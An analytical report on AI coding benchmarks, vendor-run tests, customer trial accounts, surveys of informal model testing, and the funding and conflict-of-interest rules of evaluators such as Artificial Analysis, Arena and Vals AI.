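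SWE-2.1 shows a similar pattern. Cognition trained it from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, and Moonshot has since released its own improved version, K3.1.

| Test | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (Cognition's own) | 41.3 | 19.9 | 47.3 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 71.0 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 65.8 |
| SWE Marathon | 54.9 | 38.8 | 73.1 |
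| ProgramBench | 44.0 | 31.5 | 65.0 |

Cognition's model comes closest to Opus 5.5 on Cognition's own test, where it trails by six points. It trails by 16 to 21 points on three of the other four tests. It scores twice as high as Kimi K3.1 on FrontierCode but lower on Terminal-Bench. The launch post's table leaves out Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest models on sale, which appear only on a chart of score against cost.

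A company's benchmark can favour its own models without any cheating. The FrontierCode team works alongside the team that trains SWE-2.1, and they probably share an idea of what good code looks like. In 2024 Cognition split cognition-golden into one part for training Devin and another for testing it, and reported that Devin had never seen the test tasks in training. The split stops a model from memorising answers, but a model trained on one part still learns the style of the other, and rivals' models haven't had that training.

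Cognition's ranking of other companies' models deserves more trust than its placement of its own models. It gains little by putting Anthropic above OpenAI or the reverse, and Artificial Analysis has repeated part of the measurement. Cognition has an obvious stake in how its own models rank, and their rank depends heavily on the test. It also has some stake in how the other models score, because a benchmark on which a cheap in-house model nearly matches the expensive ones helps it negotiate with every lab it buys from.

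### CursorBench, and a planned sale

Cursor sells a code editor with AI agents built in. Like Cognition, it trains models that compete with those it buys, and it scores them on a private test, CursorBench. The spring 2026 essay *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* explains how the test works. The tasks start as real requests that Cursor's engineers typed to their coding agent during normal work, and the wording stays short and vague. The code the engineers submitted serves as the reference answer, but the AI agent that does the grading can accept other solutions. Cursor replaces the tasks every two or three months.

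Cursor's in-house test may match daily work even more closely than FrontierCode, whose tasks took weeks to polish, but it is much weaker public evidence. Critics quoted in the essay objected that outsiders can't check any of it. When Cursor launched its Composer model, it also grouped competing models into classes and showed only the best score in each, so readers couldn't tell how far Composer was ahead of or behind a particular rival. Cursor has been more open since. Its March 2026 chart gave Composer 1.5 about 48 points, compared with about 64 for GPT-5.4 and about 58 for Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody outside the company runs the test, whereas Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode.

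Ownership could soon matter more to an evaluator's independence than its test methods. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), SpaceX, which owns xAI, announced in April that it planned to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year. The purchase was still only a plan in May, but Cursor was already training a much larger model with SpaceX's AI division, on SpaceX's computers, so it had a close tie to one lab whether or not the sale went through. A completed purchase would give a lab control of a test that scores its rivals and of the editor in which many programmers choose between them.

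### Four customers try Claude Opus 4.6

Labs also publish accounts of early testing. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) follows four customers who had Claude Opus 4.6 for a few days before its February release: the legal software company Harvey, the online shopping company Shopify, and bolt.new and Lovable, which both let people build apps by describing them.

| Company | Scores | Impressions | Steps against bias |
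|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | 90.2% on its own BigLaw Bench | Experienced lawyers tried legal tasks | None mentioned |
| bolt.new | Automated tests of app building, bug fixing and design; no figures given | Developers built test apps and wrote up what they saw | Testers kept early impressions to themselves |
| Shopify | None mentioned | Engineers used the model in their own work | None mentioned |
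| Lovable | Benchmarks for design and complex tasks; no figures given | Engineers built apps as "vibe checks" | None mentioned |

Harvey is the only developer with a published number. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass 90% on BigLaw Bench, Harvey's own test of legal work, which leaves open whether another lab's model had done so earlier. Opus 4.6 earned full marks on 40% of the tasks, so a lawyer would have found something to correct in most of its work. If every task counts equally, it averaged about 84% on the rest. Anthropic's article also quotes a lawyer at Harvey who found the model "smart and analytical" after one query.

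The bolt.new team did the most to protect its judgement. It opened a dedicated chat channel for the tests but asked people not to share first impressions, so that one enthusiast couldn't sway the others. By the end of the first day, the testers were pooling their notes. The precaution was easy and sensible, but it doesn't help with a different bias, because all the testers apparently knew they were using the new model and were presumably hoping for an improvement.

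The bolt.new team's strongest example is a bug that Opus 4.6 diagnosed on its first attempt after the previous model had failed to fix it in more than five. Bugs that the old model failed to fix are a biased sample, because developers remember them and save them for the next release. If the old model had a one-in-five chance of fixing the bug on each attempt, it would still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and it might have succeeded on the sixth. To compare the models fairly, bolt.new would have had to run both several times on the same bug, and preferably on a few bugs that the old model had fixed as well. The same problem applies to the test by Lovable's engineering lead, Alexandre Pesant, who tried Opus 4.6 on a subway-mapping project that earlier models had failed to complete.

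Shopify's engineers tried the model in planning routines they had already built around Claude, which favors a new Claude model over a competitor's. But one of their trials had a solid check. Ben Lafferty, a staff engineer, had the model translate a large software library from one programming language to another, and the model ran the library's existing tests on its translation.

Anthropic chose these four companies, wrote the article and published it. The article says that not all the feedback was glowing and that candour is the point of the exercise, but it doesn't name any faults that testers found. Cognition's posts on its own site are more useful here, since even the friendly ones list things that went wrong. Anthropic's article also doesn't name any other lab's model, so its stories could help a Claude customer decide whether to upgrade but would be little use to someone choosing between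 Claude and GPT.

### Whether a score has ever changed a partnership

None of these accounts describes a score that won or lost a lab a contract, and no clear case seems to be public. The closest is Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (29 September 2025), which announced a new Devin that was twice as fast as the old one and 12% better on Cognition's "Junior Developer Evals". Cognition had rebuilt its main product around one lab's model and gave a benchmark score as part of the reason.

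Much of the rebuilding dealt with the model's quirks. For example, Sonnet 4.5 tracked how much text it could still hold in memory and took shortcuts when it estimated that it was running out of room, even when it had plenty left. Cognition found that the model behaved better when given a memory of a million tokens but quietly limited to using 200,000.

But the 12% compares the new Devin with the old one, so it combines the gains from the model and the engineering, and it involves no competing lab. As with Astra, Cognition must have started the work before it had a final score, and it kept the old Devin available for customers who preferred it. If anything, the episode suggests that scores might change partnerships less than one would expect, because once a company has rebuilt its product to suit one lab's model, a rival's model has to be enough better to justify another rebuild.

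Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research and a co-creator of FrontierCode, told Anthropic in a July 2026 interview, "We trust no eval" (*Working at the frontier*, 2026). Earlier models had scored very well on benchmarks but performed badly when engineers used them, so the company now has its most discerning developers spend a real working day with each new model and asks whether they would keep the code.

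Claude Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, compared with about 10% for the previous Opus, and the team first thought the test had a bug. Its engineers would normally argue for weeks over whether such a jump was real, but this time their experience using the model matched the score and convinced them. Alberti called the result "kind of a shocker". He was speaking to a supplier that wanted a good story about its new model, although neither company had an obvious reason to advertise his distrust of benchmarks.

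*The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, comes closer to saying that measurements drove a choice. It says that OpenAI's coding model trailed on "most metrics" for about six months, and that Claude Opus became the firm's everyday tool as a result. GPT-5.5 then caught up, and the staff began using it too. But "metrics" could mean almost anything, and analysts can change tools without ending a partnership.

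Companies have good reason to keep quiet about the cases that would settle the question, because a developer that dropped a lab over a bad score may still want early access to that lab's next model. A score can also affect a relationship without ending it. Devin offers models from several labs along with Cognition's own, so a model that scores better may simply get more of the work. The evidence for that would be in the labs' monthly bills to Cognition, which neither side publishes.

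## Surveys and interviews: benchmarks against hands-on testing

Neither labs nor developers publish those bills, so researchers have asked people how they test and choose models. Of the two most detailed studies, both from 2026, one surveyed people who try out models informally and the other interviewed people who build products on them.

### A survey of people who test by feel

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers who answered posts on sites such as X and Reddit. Nearly all had technical backgrounds, and about half called themselves experts in AI or machine learning. Most (82%) said they had vibe-tested a model.

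That figure is weak evidence about AI users in general. The questionnaire opened with "Welcome to the Vibe-Testing AI Study!", so people who never vibe-test had little reason to continue. It also defined vibe-testing broadly enough to include noticing, even unconsciously, whether a model "feels" good to work with, which almost anyone who has used two chatbots has done.

The answers about method are more useful. Nearly three quarters of respondents tried tasks from their own work, and 65% compared different models' answers. Only 39% ran the same prompt more than once. Asked whether they had a regular set of test prompts, 51% said they improvised and 10% said they had a consistent set. Most of the rest were in between.

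Of those who answered a question about benchmarks, 86% had at some point found a model much better or worse than its scores suggested. The paper emphasizes this gap. But respondents also rated how closely their impressions usually matched published results, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very closely), and half chose 5 or 6. The two results are compatible, since a person can be surprised once or twice and still find that benchmarks are mostly right.

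When asked what benchmarks measure badly, 61% of respondents chose fit with their own workflow, 41% chose style or personality, and 34% chose the handling of vague requests. The paper also reports that 83% were interested in a tool that would make their testing more structured or automatic, though only 33% said they would use one and 51% said "maybe".

### Turning impressions into a procedure

Itzhak and colleagues then tried to build such a tool. They collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, and concluded that informal testers personalise both the questions they ask and the way they judge the answers. Their program does the same. One model turns a short description of a user into a profile and rewrites benchmark questions as that user might ask them. LLM judges then compare two models' answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer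 passes the benchmark's own tests, it wins; otherwise the judges' preferences decide the winner.

The team tried this on short programming problems with four invented users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. As a control, it also reworded the questions without adding anything about the user. The table shows the share of comparisons that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 won against an older OpenAI model and a small open-weight one on 100 problems from one benchmark.

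| Opponent | Invented user | Original question | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

On the original questions, the judges nearly always thought a beginner would prefer the weaker model, GPT-OSS-20B. It explained its code like a tutor, while GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution. Once the question made clear that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 won most comparisons, presumably because it started explaining too. The neutral rewording changed very little, so GPT-5.1's gain came from the information about the user.

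Hardly any of this was about whether the code worked. When the researchers counted a problem as a tie if both models solved it, 93% of the comparisons between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o on the original questions were ties. A buyer who only needs working code would have seen little difference between the two models.

The experiment has a conflict of interest of its own, because GPT-5.1 rewrote the questions and also helped judge contests it took part in. When the researchers removed the judges that were also contestants, GPT-5.1's share of wins against GPT-OSS-20B fell from 58% to 40% for the advanced developer, but only from 77% to 72% for the beginner. In another run, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B rewrote the questions and GPT-5.1 did no judging. GPT-5.1 then won 40% of the beginner's comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B, up from 4% on the original questions, though the smaller model still won more often.

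Six graduate students also checked the judges' verdicts on 32 comparisons and agreed with them 89% of the time on the original questions. Only eight of the comparisons used rewritten questions, and agreement on those was low. The paper's main result depends on the rewritten questions, so nobody has yet shown that people would change their minds as the judges did. The paper is still a good demonstration that which model is best can depend on the user.

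### What product teams do

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025. They worked on products such as a system that writes up clinical conversations, a legal research tool and chatbots for employees, at companies with anywhere from fewer than five staff to more than 500. Most of them rented their models from labs.

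Twelve began with vibe checks, which one called "irreplaceable". Seventeen collected feedback from users and 15 brought in experts such as lawyers. Some teams consulted leaderboards (public rankings of models) when picking one, and one participant used them to "narrow down my search". None reported running a full suite of general benchmarks on a product. An engineer who built process-automation software called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his purposes.

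The complaint makes sense because a benchmark scores a model, while these teams had to judge products that also include instructions, a document search and an interface. Standards also vary by product. In a clinical report, a single wrong word can reverse the meaning. A list of banned words that works elsewhere fails in a music catalogue, where lyrics contain all of them and, as one participant pointed out, there is an act called Child Abuse.

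But the complaint was about general tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and about whether a finished product was good enough. Several participants did look at scores when choosing which lab's model to build on. The interviews also took place before the Artificial Analysis index gave most of its weight to long coding and office tasks.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, had heard something similar from 19 people in research, product development and policy. A low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it released. One software developer had never seen anyone "launch or not launch" because of a benchmark. Academic researchers, however, considered a better score enough to count a model as an improvement, and one participant said a paper that didn't beat the benchmark wouldn't get published.

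### From vibe check to test

Some of van der Maden's participants had made their impressions more systematic. The designer of a creative-writing assistant kept a large spreadsheet, ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the lines aloud and scored each one. The maker of a learning platform turned his likes and dislikes about the output into a list of criteria for an LLM judge, but made the final decision himself. A data scientist used his first impressions to decide what to look for, generated many samples with different models and settings, and had users rate them.

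Eleven participants had tried to turn such habits into something reusable, and most hadn't yet succeeded. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary response to unpredictable software, and that researchers should help teams organise them instead of trying to replace them. The interviews partly support this, since capable people keep returning to vibe checks. But people also stick with methods that work badly, and the study couldn't measure how often the impressions were right.

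Seventeen of the 19 had results but didn't know what to do with them, which is the problem the paper's title refers to. One team gave its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team hadn't noticed this and accepted her criticism, but it couldn't tell whether to change the instructions, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies. Another team scored "groundedness", or whether answers were based on the documents the system had found, partly because its managers objected to that measure least. When a researcher there asked what would happen if the score was 0.5, the best answer she got was that they would monitor for trends. Nobody would say whether the company would withdraw the product over a bad score.

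When a team is choosing between labs, the cause of a difference in results should be easier to identify, because the team can swap the model and leave everything else alone. The paper recommends changing one thing at a time for this reason. But a mature product is usually tuned to its current model, as Devin was to Sonnet 4.5, so a straight swap favours the current supplier.

### Three things "objective" can mean

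People who call benchmarks more objective than hands-on testing may mean that the result is repeatable, that the tester has no stake in it, or that it rests on facts that matter to the decision. Whether benchmarks are more objective depends on which of these they mean.

Standard benchmark scores are more repeatable than the results of informal testing because the tasks and scoring are fixed. The remaining variation is usually small. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites an experiment by Ayyagari in which four LLM judges graded the same material ten times. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of the verdicts changed, mostly on close calls, and the main judge's overall ranking stayed the same. An informal tester who improvises the prompts and runs each one once can't tell how much the result would vary.

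Neither outside benchmarks nor hands-on testing is clearly more independent. An outside evaluator may have labs as customers, while a company testing for itself mostly wants a good model at a good price, and no lab pays it for its conclusions. But the company's employees have their own interests. A team that has spent a year adapting its product to one lab's model has good reason to find the alternatives disappointing, and a manager who signed the last contract may not want to hear that it was a mistake. These employees have less influence over an outside evaluator's score than over their own company's tests.

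Hands-on testing is more relevant than benchmarks, at least when testers use their real work, though the few requests they think of on launch day aren't a fair sample of a year's tasks. General benchmark scores are also more relevant than their critics suggest. *TRUEBench* (2025), a test of everyday assistant work, found that two established benchmarks accounted for 83% and 73% of the variation in models' scores on it. Individual models' ranks still differed a lot between tests. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, ranked 16th and 19th on the established benchmarks and ninth on TRUEBench.

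*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) gathered 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and predicted missing scores from known ones. The predictions kept 92% of the rankings between pairs of models, allowing a margin of five points. The leading models are often less than five points apart, so general scores can separate strong models from weak ones but are less helpful for choosing among the strong ones, which is what buyers usually have to do. Both studies also compare benchmarks with other benchmarks, not with results at work.

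### The case for each, and for a private test

The best argument for standard scores may be that few buyers would replace them with careful testing. For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers, seven of whom relied mainly on peers' recommendations when choosing models. One put the share at 90%. The paper reports that all eight distrusted leaderboards but used them as rough guides. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that five had barely heard of leaderboards and only three described using rankings to narrow their options. With such a small group, the exact numbers don't matter much. But if the alternative to a score is a colleague's recommendation, scores look much better. They also cover dozens of models, more than any buyer has time to try.

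The case for hands-on testing is that a lab can't train its model on questions it has never seen, and that people notice faults nobody thought to measure. One of Hardy's participants, who worked on the capabilities of future models, said hands-on testing is "the only thing that doesn't get invalidated" when a new kind of model appears.

A buyer can get much of the repeatability of benchmarks and the relevance of hands-on testing from a private test on its own tasks. It would collect real requests, write the grading criteria before seeing any answers, hide the models' names from the graders and run each task several times. The company could repeat the test internally, and the labs couldn't prepare for it. Cursor does roughly this, and bolt.new was moving towards it when it asked its testers to keep their first impressions to themselves.

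Such a test takes time to build and maintain, and outsiders can't check it, as with CursorBench. If it is small enough for a single company to build and maintain, its results also depend a lot on chance. The middle of the ranking is unreliable as well. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark made from real workplace sessions, found that capable LLM judges agreed on which systems were strong or weak but disagreed about the order of those in between.

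A buyer who uses an LLM judge may also reintroduce a lab's influence. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a judge recognises 90% of the good answers from an old version of a product but only 87% of those from a new version. The new version gives good answers 65% of the time, two percentage points more often than the old one, yet the judge scores it a quarter of a point lower. Adding more questions makes this result more precise but doesn't correct it. If the judge comes from one of the competing labs and scores its own lab's style slightly higher, it could distort a choice between suppliers in the same way.

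### Does either method lead to better choices?

None of these studies answers this. Itzhak's volunteers and van der Maden's interviewees described their own habits, which people don't always do accurately. Neither study looked at which models people then bought or whether the purchases worked out. Sadeghi and colleagues say that researchers still need to track how leaderboards affect actual choices. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that evaluators should judge benchmarks by how well they predict results in use, but concedes that it has no data linking rankings to the performance of deployed systems.

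Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, comes closest. He asks whether, across many changes to a product, those that improve its test score also improve what its users do. He tried the method on old experiments in which the news site Upworthy had shown randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. An LLM judge scored how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and he compared the scores with clicks across 183 experiments. After he corrected for measurement error, differences in the judge's scores explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. This relationship was too weak for any headline to pass his decision rule on the score alone.

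The result shows that a precise, repeatable score can be nearly worthless for a particular decision, and that a company can find this out only by comparing past scores with past results. It doesn't discredit benchmarks in general, because headlines aren't AI models and Schultzberg knowingly chose the mismatch between clear headlines and clickable ones.

Schultzberg's paper also helps explain why such evidence is scarce. A company that acts on scores alone, such as a developer that always buys the top-scoring model, never learns how the alternative would have done with its customers. He proposes continuing to test a random share of the decisions that the scores have already settled. A developer choosing between labs could keep sending a small random share of its work to the second-best model.

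Even then, overall success rates could mislead the developer. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two email-writing models. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the better model's drafts are often excellent, so its users then trust it with difficult emails, while the weaker model's users mostly stick to routine ones. Over two rounds, the better model succeeds 81% of the time and the weaker one 87%, even though the better model does at least as well on both kinds of email. A company that compared only these rates would keep the weaker model, so it also needs to record how difficult the requests were.

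## What evaluators' own documents say about money, investors and rules

Most buyers never check a score against results at work, so they have to decide how far to trust whoever produced it. Artificial Analysis, Arena and Vals AI are all businesses that sell testing both to companies that build AI and to companies that buy it. Most of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from the evaluators' and their investors' websites, interviews and funding announcements.

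| | Artificial Analysis | Arena | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Subscribers, large companies, AI companies | Labs, large companies, developers | Labs and large companies |
| What they buy | Reports, data, private benchmarks | Private evaluations by Arena's users | Private evaluations, licensed test questions |
| Investors include | Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Adam D'Angelo | Felicis, University of California, Andreessen Horowitz | Andreessen Horowitz, 8VC, Bloomberg Beta |
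| What a lab can get before release | A test of its unreleased model | Users' votes on its unreleased model, and their conversations with it | Scores within hours, practice questions under licence |
| Published rule on money | No payment for results, methods or listing | Same method for every public model | None on its methodology or "About" page |

### Artificial Analysis: free rankings and paid advice

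Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, who founded Artificial Analysis, explained the business in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). In 2023 Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant and needed to know which models were good enough for each step and what they cost. Labs' own scores were little help because each lab prompted its models differently. He recalled that Google, wanting a higher score than GPT-4's, wrote 32 worked examples for every MMLU exam topic and gave them to Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The founders paid for their first tests themselves, spending hundreds of dollars.

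By January 2026 the company had just over 20 staff and two main groups of customers. Businesses buy data and reports, such as a guide to choosing between renting a model and running one on leased chips. Companies that build AI buy private benchmarking, which Cameron said helps them "understand what they've built". Hill-Smith said of the public rankings that "no one pays to be on the website".

The basic subscription costs $417 a month per seat, or about $5,000 a year. The company doesn't publish a price for private benchmarking. If a lab paid, say, $500,000 a year for it, losing that lab would cost the company as much revenue as losing 100 basic seats.

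Artificial Analysis tells customers on its subscription page that providers can't pay for "results, methodology changes, or listing on the website". This rule clearly bars the most obvious abuse, but it doesn't cover what a lab might learn from private benchmarking. A lab that commissions private tests may find out which faults lower its score and fix them before its next public score. It wouldn't have paid for a result, but it would have had help that a lab with a smaller budget wouldn't.

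The interviewer also asked whether labs gave the company special deals on running their models. The answer in the transcript is that there is "a mix", and the conversation then moves to another subject. The size of any discount matters more now than in 2023, since a full index run with Claude Fable 5 cost almost $10,000.

### What the "mystery shopper" check catches

Labs sometimes let Artificial Analysis test a model before release through a private endpoint, an internet address the lab sets up for the evaluator. Nobody outside the lab can see which model is answering, so the lab could put a stronger version there, or let the same model run longer on each answer, and then sell the public a cheaper version.

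Artificial Analysis guards against this by running its tests through the private endpoint, then repeating the intelligence and speed tests as an ordinary customer, using accounts that aren't linked to its web domain. For a new model, the repeat tests presumably have to wait until the model is on sale. If the scores from these accounts are clearly lower, the lab supplied something special to the evaluator. The check would also reveal smaller favours, such as faster servers for an account the lab recognises. Hill-Smith said that the company tells every lab about the policy and that none has objected.

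A lab whose private version scored one point higher than its public one would probably still escape notice. Hill-Smith said the company repeats its tests until the index is accurate to within about one point, with 95% confidence. If each of two honest measurements can be off by that much, they can differ by about 1.4 points (one times the square root of two). When version 5 of the index came out, one point separated first and second place.

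Using an unfamiliar account also doesn't hide secret test questions from the lab, because they pass through its servers whenever its model answers them. A lab that kept the questions from the private test could recognise them when they came back from a stranger's account, and send them to the better model again. This would take planning, and several employees would have to keep quiet, so it's much less likely than an innocent mismatch between two versions. ARC Prize makes every lab it tests agree not to retain its questions, mainly to prevent leaks, but the agreement would also make this trick harder.

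The check also can't show that a model's score is deserved. If a lab has trained a model for exactly the kinds of task on the index, everybody gets the same model and the two runs agree. Hill-Smith called this the biggest problem, though he thought it was more conceptual than underhand, because labs target whatever evaluators measure.

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began running the official weights of some open-weight models itself and comparing hosting companies' versions with that copy, because hosts sometimes compress a model to save money or introduce bugs. This is a stronger check than it has for OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models, whose weights outsiders don't have. For those, it can only compare one of the lab's endpoints with another.

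When he described the policy, Hill-Smith didn't say how often the company anonymously re-tests models or whether it has ever found a mismatch. Publishing this information would make the policy far more convincing.

### Its backers

Artificial Analysis lists eight backers, all individuals. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, has the clearest tie to a lab. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists him as an independent director of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the board of OpenAI's business. An organisation chart by Palazzolo (2026) for The Information still listed him as a director in July 2026. So an investor in Artificial Analysis also helps oversee one of the labs it ranks. Nothing suggests he influences the scores, and an Anthropic model led the index in October.

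Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who run the start-up programme AI Grant, gave Artificial Analysis a full seed round, its first large investment. Their connection to Meta, another lab on the index, is less certain. Press reports in 2025 said both men were joining the company to work on AI, but it's unconfirmed whether either was still there in late 2026.

The list also includes Shawn Wang (swyx), who conducted the Latent Space interview and whose retweet in early 2024 helped the site find an audience. He asked sensible questions about discounts and manipulation, but he isn't a neutral interviewer, and much of the company's public defence of its independence comes from that interview.

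### Arena and its $100 million

Arena started in 2023 as a student project at Berkeley. Wei-Lin Chiang and his fellow students had built an open-source chatbot and wanted to prove that it was better than Stanford's, according to Quinn's *In The Arena*, an article published by Arena's investor Felicis. The site outgrew the project. Chiang's co-founder, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said that without a company they would have been "resource-starved" and the site probably wouldn't have survived. Arena incorporated in April 2025.

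Arena began selling evaluations in September that year. LMArena's *New Product* offered labs, businesses and developers detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback, samples of the underlying data and guaranteed delivery times. By December, the service's annualized revenue was $30 million. By June 2026 it had reached $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). These figures extrapolate from a short period, and $100 million a year is about $8.3 million a month. Arena charges by usage, so a lab could cut its spending between models without cancelling anything.

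Arena doesn't publish how much of its revenue comes from labs. Sacra, which researches private companies, infers from Arena's fast growth that its early revenue came mostly from a few labs and large companies. This is plausible because a new service would struggle to collect $2.5 million a month from small customers after four months.

The service can also influence the ranking without any dishonesty. Angelopoulos said Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Surge, Scale AI and Mercor, which supply labs with human labour for improving models. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a lab that tests an unreleased model also receives users' conversations with it, "to help them improve their models". A lab that frequently takes part will probably get better at pleasing Arena's voters, and Arena then ranks the improved model.

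When it launched the paid service, LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method, to reserve "a sizable portion" of its testing for publicly available models, to keep key data public and to offer flexible prices to nonprofits and makers of open-weight models. Its April 2026 policy makes some of this specific enough to check:

- At least one model in every comparison must be public, and at least 20% of comparisons must be between public models only.
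- A public model needs at least 1,000 votes for a rating, and nobody can halt its test once it has begun.
- A lab that wants a leaderboard score for an early release on Arena must confirm in writing that the public will get an identical model.
- Votes from before a model's release count only provisionally, until Arena has collected enough new ones.

The last rule serves much the same purpose as Artificial Analysis' disguised accounts, since the new votes are on the model that the public gets. The 20% rule is weaker than it looks, because it allows up to four in five comparisons to include a model that the public can't yet use. A company that guarantees customers a delivery date also has to find enough voters for those customers' models. Arena states that its formula corrects for how often each model appears. It has published the formula and says that anyone can audit the leaderboard, but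 it releases only a fraction of its data, so an outsider can check the method thoroughly but the leaderboard only in part.

Arena may also be gaining a financial stake in the results. Sacra reports that Arena now offers software that uses its voting data to choose a model for each request, and an interface through which other companies' products can send their traffic. A business that directs paying customers' requests to models has a reason to care which models they use, particularly if one lab offers it better terms than another. There is no sign that this has affected the leaderboard.

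In January 2026 Arena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. LMArena (2026) named eight investors, none of them a lab. Felicis and the University of California's investment arm led the round, and the other six were venture firms, including Andreessen Horowitz. TechCrunch (2026), introducing a podcast with the founders, still asked how they could be neutral when the companies they rank are "also their backers". The phrase may refer loosely to the labs' spending on evaluations, or to venture firms that also own shares in labs.

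Andreessen Horowitz has the longest history with Arena. According to *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, another Latent Space episode, the firm's Anjney Midha set up a legal entity for the project and gave it grants before the researchers had decided to start a company.

### Vals AI, the newest of the three to raise big money

Andreessen Horowitz is also the lead investor in Vals AI, so the same firm has a stake in two competing evaluators. In *Series A*, Vals co-founder Krishnan (2026) announced in August 2026 that the company had raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. He wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all cited its results in their documentation, and that some of the largest corporate users of AI chose models with its help. He put revenue at eight times the total for 2025 but gave no figure. In *Vals AI*, Sacra reports that Vals sells to both labs and large companies,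 negotiates each contract, publishes no prices, and uses its free public scores mainly to win customers.

Vals keeps its test questions secret, and its investors say that it also limits how often anyone can run them. But according to Vals AI's *Methodology*, most of its own benchmarks come with a larger "private validation set", and Vals sells companies licenses to use this set internally. Vals provides statistical evidence that scores on this set track scores on the real test.

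That evidence makes the set worth buying, but it also means a lab could buy an advantage on the secret test from Vals. If a lab licenses the set and adjusts its model until the score goes up, its score on the secret test should go up too. Vals doesn't state whether any labs have licensed the set, or which ones. The practice may do some good, because a model that gets better at realistic financial analysis on the validation set may also get better at it for customers. But buyers comparing two labs would still want to know if only one of them had practised.

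Vals also describes itself on its *About Vals* page as "the independent evaluator of artificial intelligence." Neither that page nor the methodology has a rule about what customers can't buy, though the company may well have one internally.

To explain why Vals should be trustworthy, its lead investor wrote in *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) that "every market eventually needs an independent scorekeeper" and compared Vals with the credit-rating agencies Moody's and S&P and with companies' auditors. But rating agencies and auditors get most of their fees from the companies they judge, so the comparison also gives a reason to question Vals's independence.

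### Why a bought ranking would be worthless

The evaluators' main defence is that their business depends on being independent. Hill-Smith said there is "no use doing what we do unless it's independent", and Cameron joked that customers "can't pay us for better results". *LMArena's $1.7B Vision* describes Arena's public leaderboard as "a charity, not a pay-to-play system", which models can't pay to join or leave. A lab wants a high rank because buyers trust the ranking. If buyers learned that ranks were for sale, the lab would have wasted its money and the evaluator would lose its other customers.

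Hill-Smith also argued that labs police one another. He said they accept his disguised accounts because each wants to believe that "none of their competitors could manipulate what we're doing". Rival labs are better at this policing than buyers because they have the staff and computers to repeat a public test and know roughly what a competitor's model can do. If Artificial Analysis gave one lab ten undeserved points, the others would probably notice within days and complain loudly.

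Some of its choices fit the defence. The January 2026 version of the index introduced AA-Omniscience, which deducts points for wrong answers. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that only five models scored above zero at launch, and that the highest, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13 out of 100. An evaluator trying to please labs would be unlikely to choose a test that made nearly all of them look bad.

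The argument has gaps, though. Many of the questions on the index are secret, so rivals can't repeat those tests, which makes it harder for them to catch an evaluator's mistakes. Rivals also have no reason to complain about a bias that helps them all, as might happen if a test ignored the cost of correcting a model's errors.

### Bias that nobody can point to

Reputation works best against bias that someone can identify. An evaluator that sold a lab ten points on its index would leave evidence, such as a payment or a score that others can't reproduce. But it could favor a lab by choosing one reasonable test over another without leaving such evidence, because no correct version of the index exists for comparison.

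The January revision of the index shows how this could happen. At the time of the Latent Space interview, Gemini 3 Pro led the old version, followed by Claude Opus. After Artificial Analysis replaced three tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro 48. The company had good reason for the change, since the best models scored about 90% on one of the old tests and 97% on another, too high to distinguish them well. But other equally hard tests might have kept Gemini ahead.

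Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra also depended partly on how Artificial Analysis weighted its benchmarks. It gave 15% each to FrontierCode, where Claude was four points ahead, and Terminal-Bench-Science, where Claude was four points behind. If Artificial Analysis had given them 5% and 25%, the lead would have shrunk by 0.8 points, to almost nothing. A buyer might find either set of weights reasonable, and would have no way to tell whether the evaluator had a favourite.

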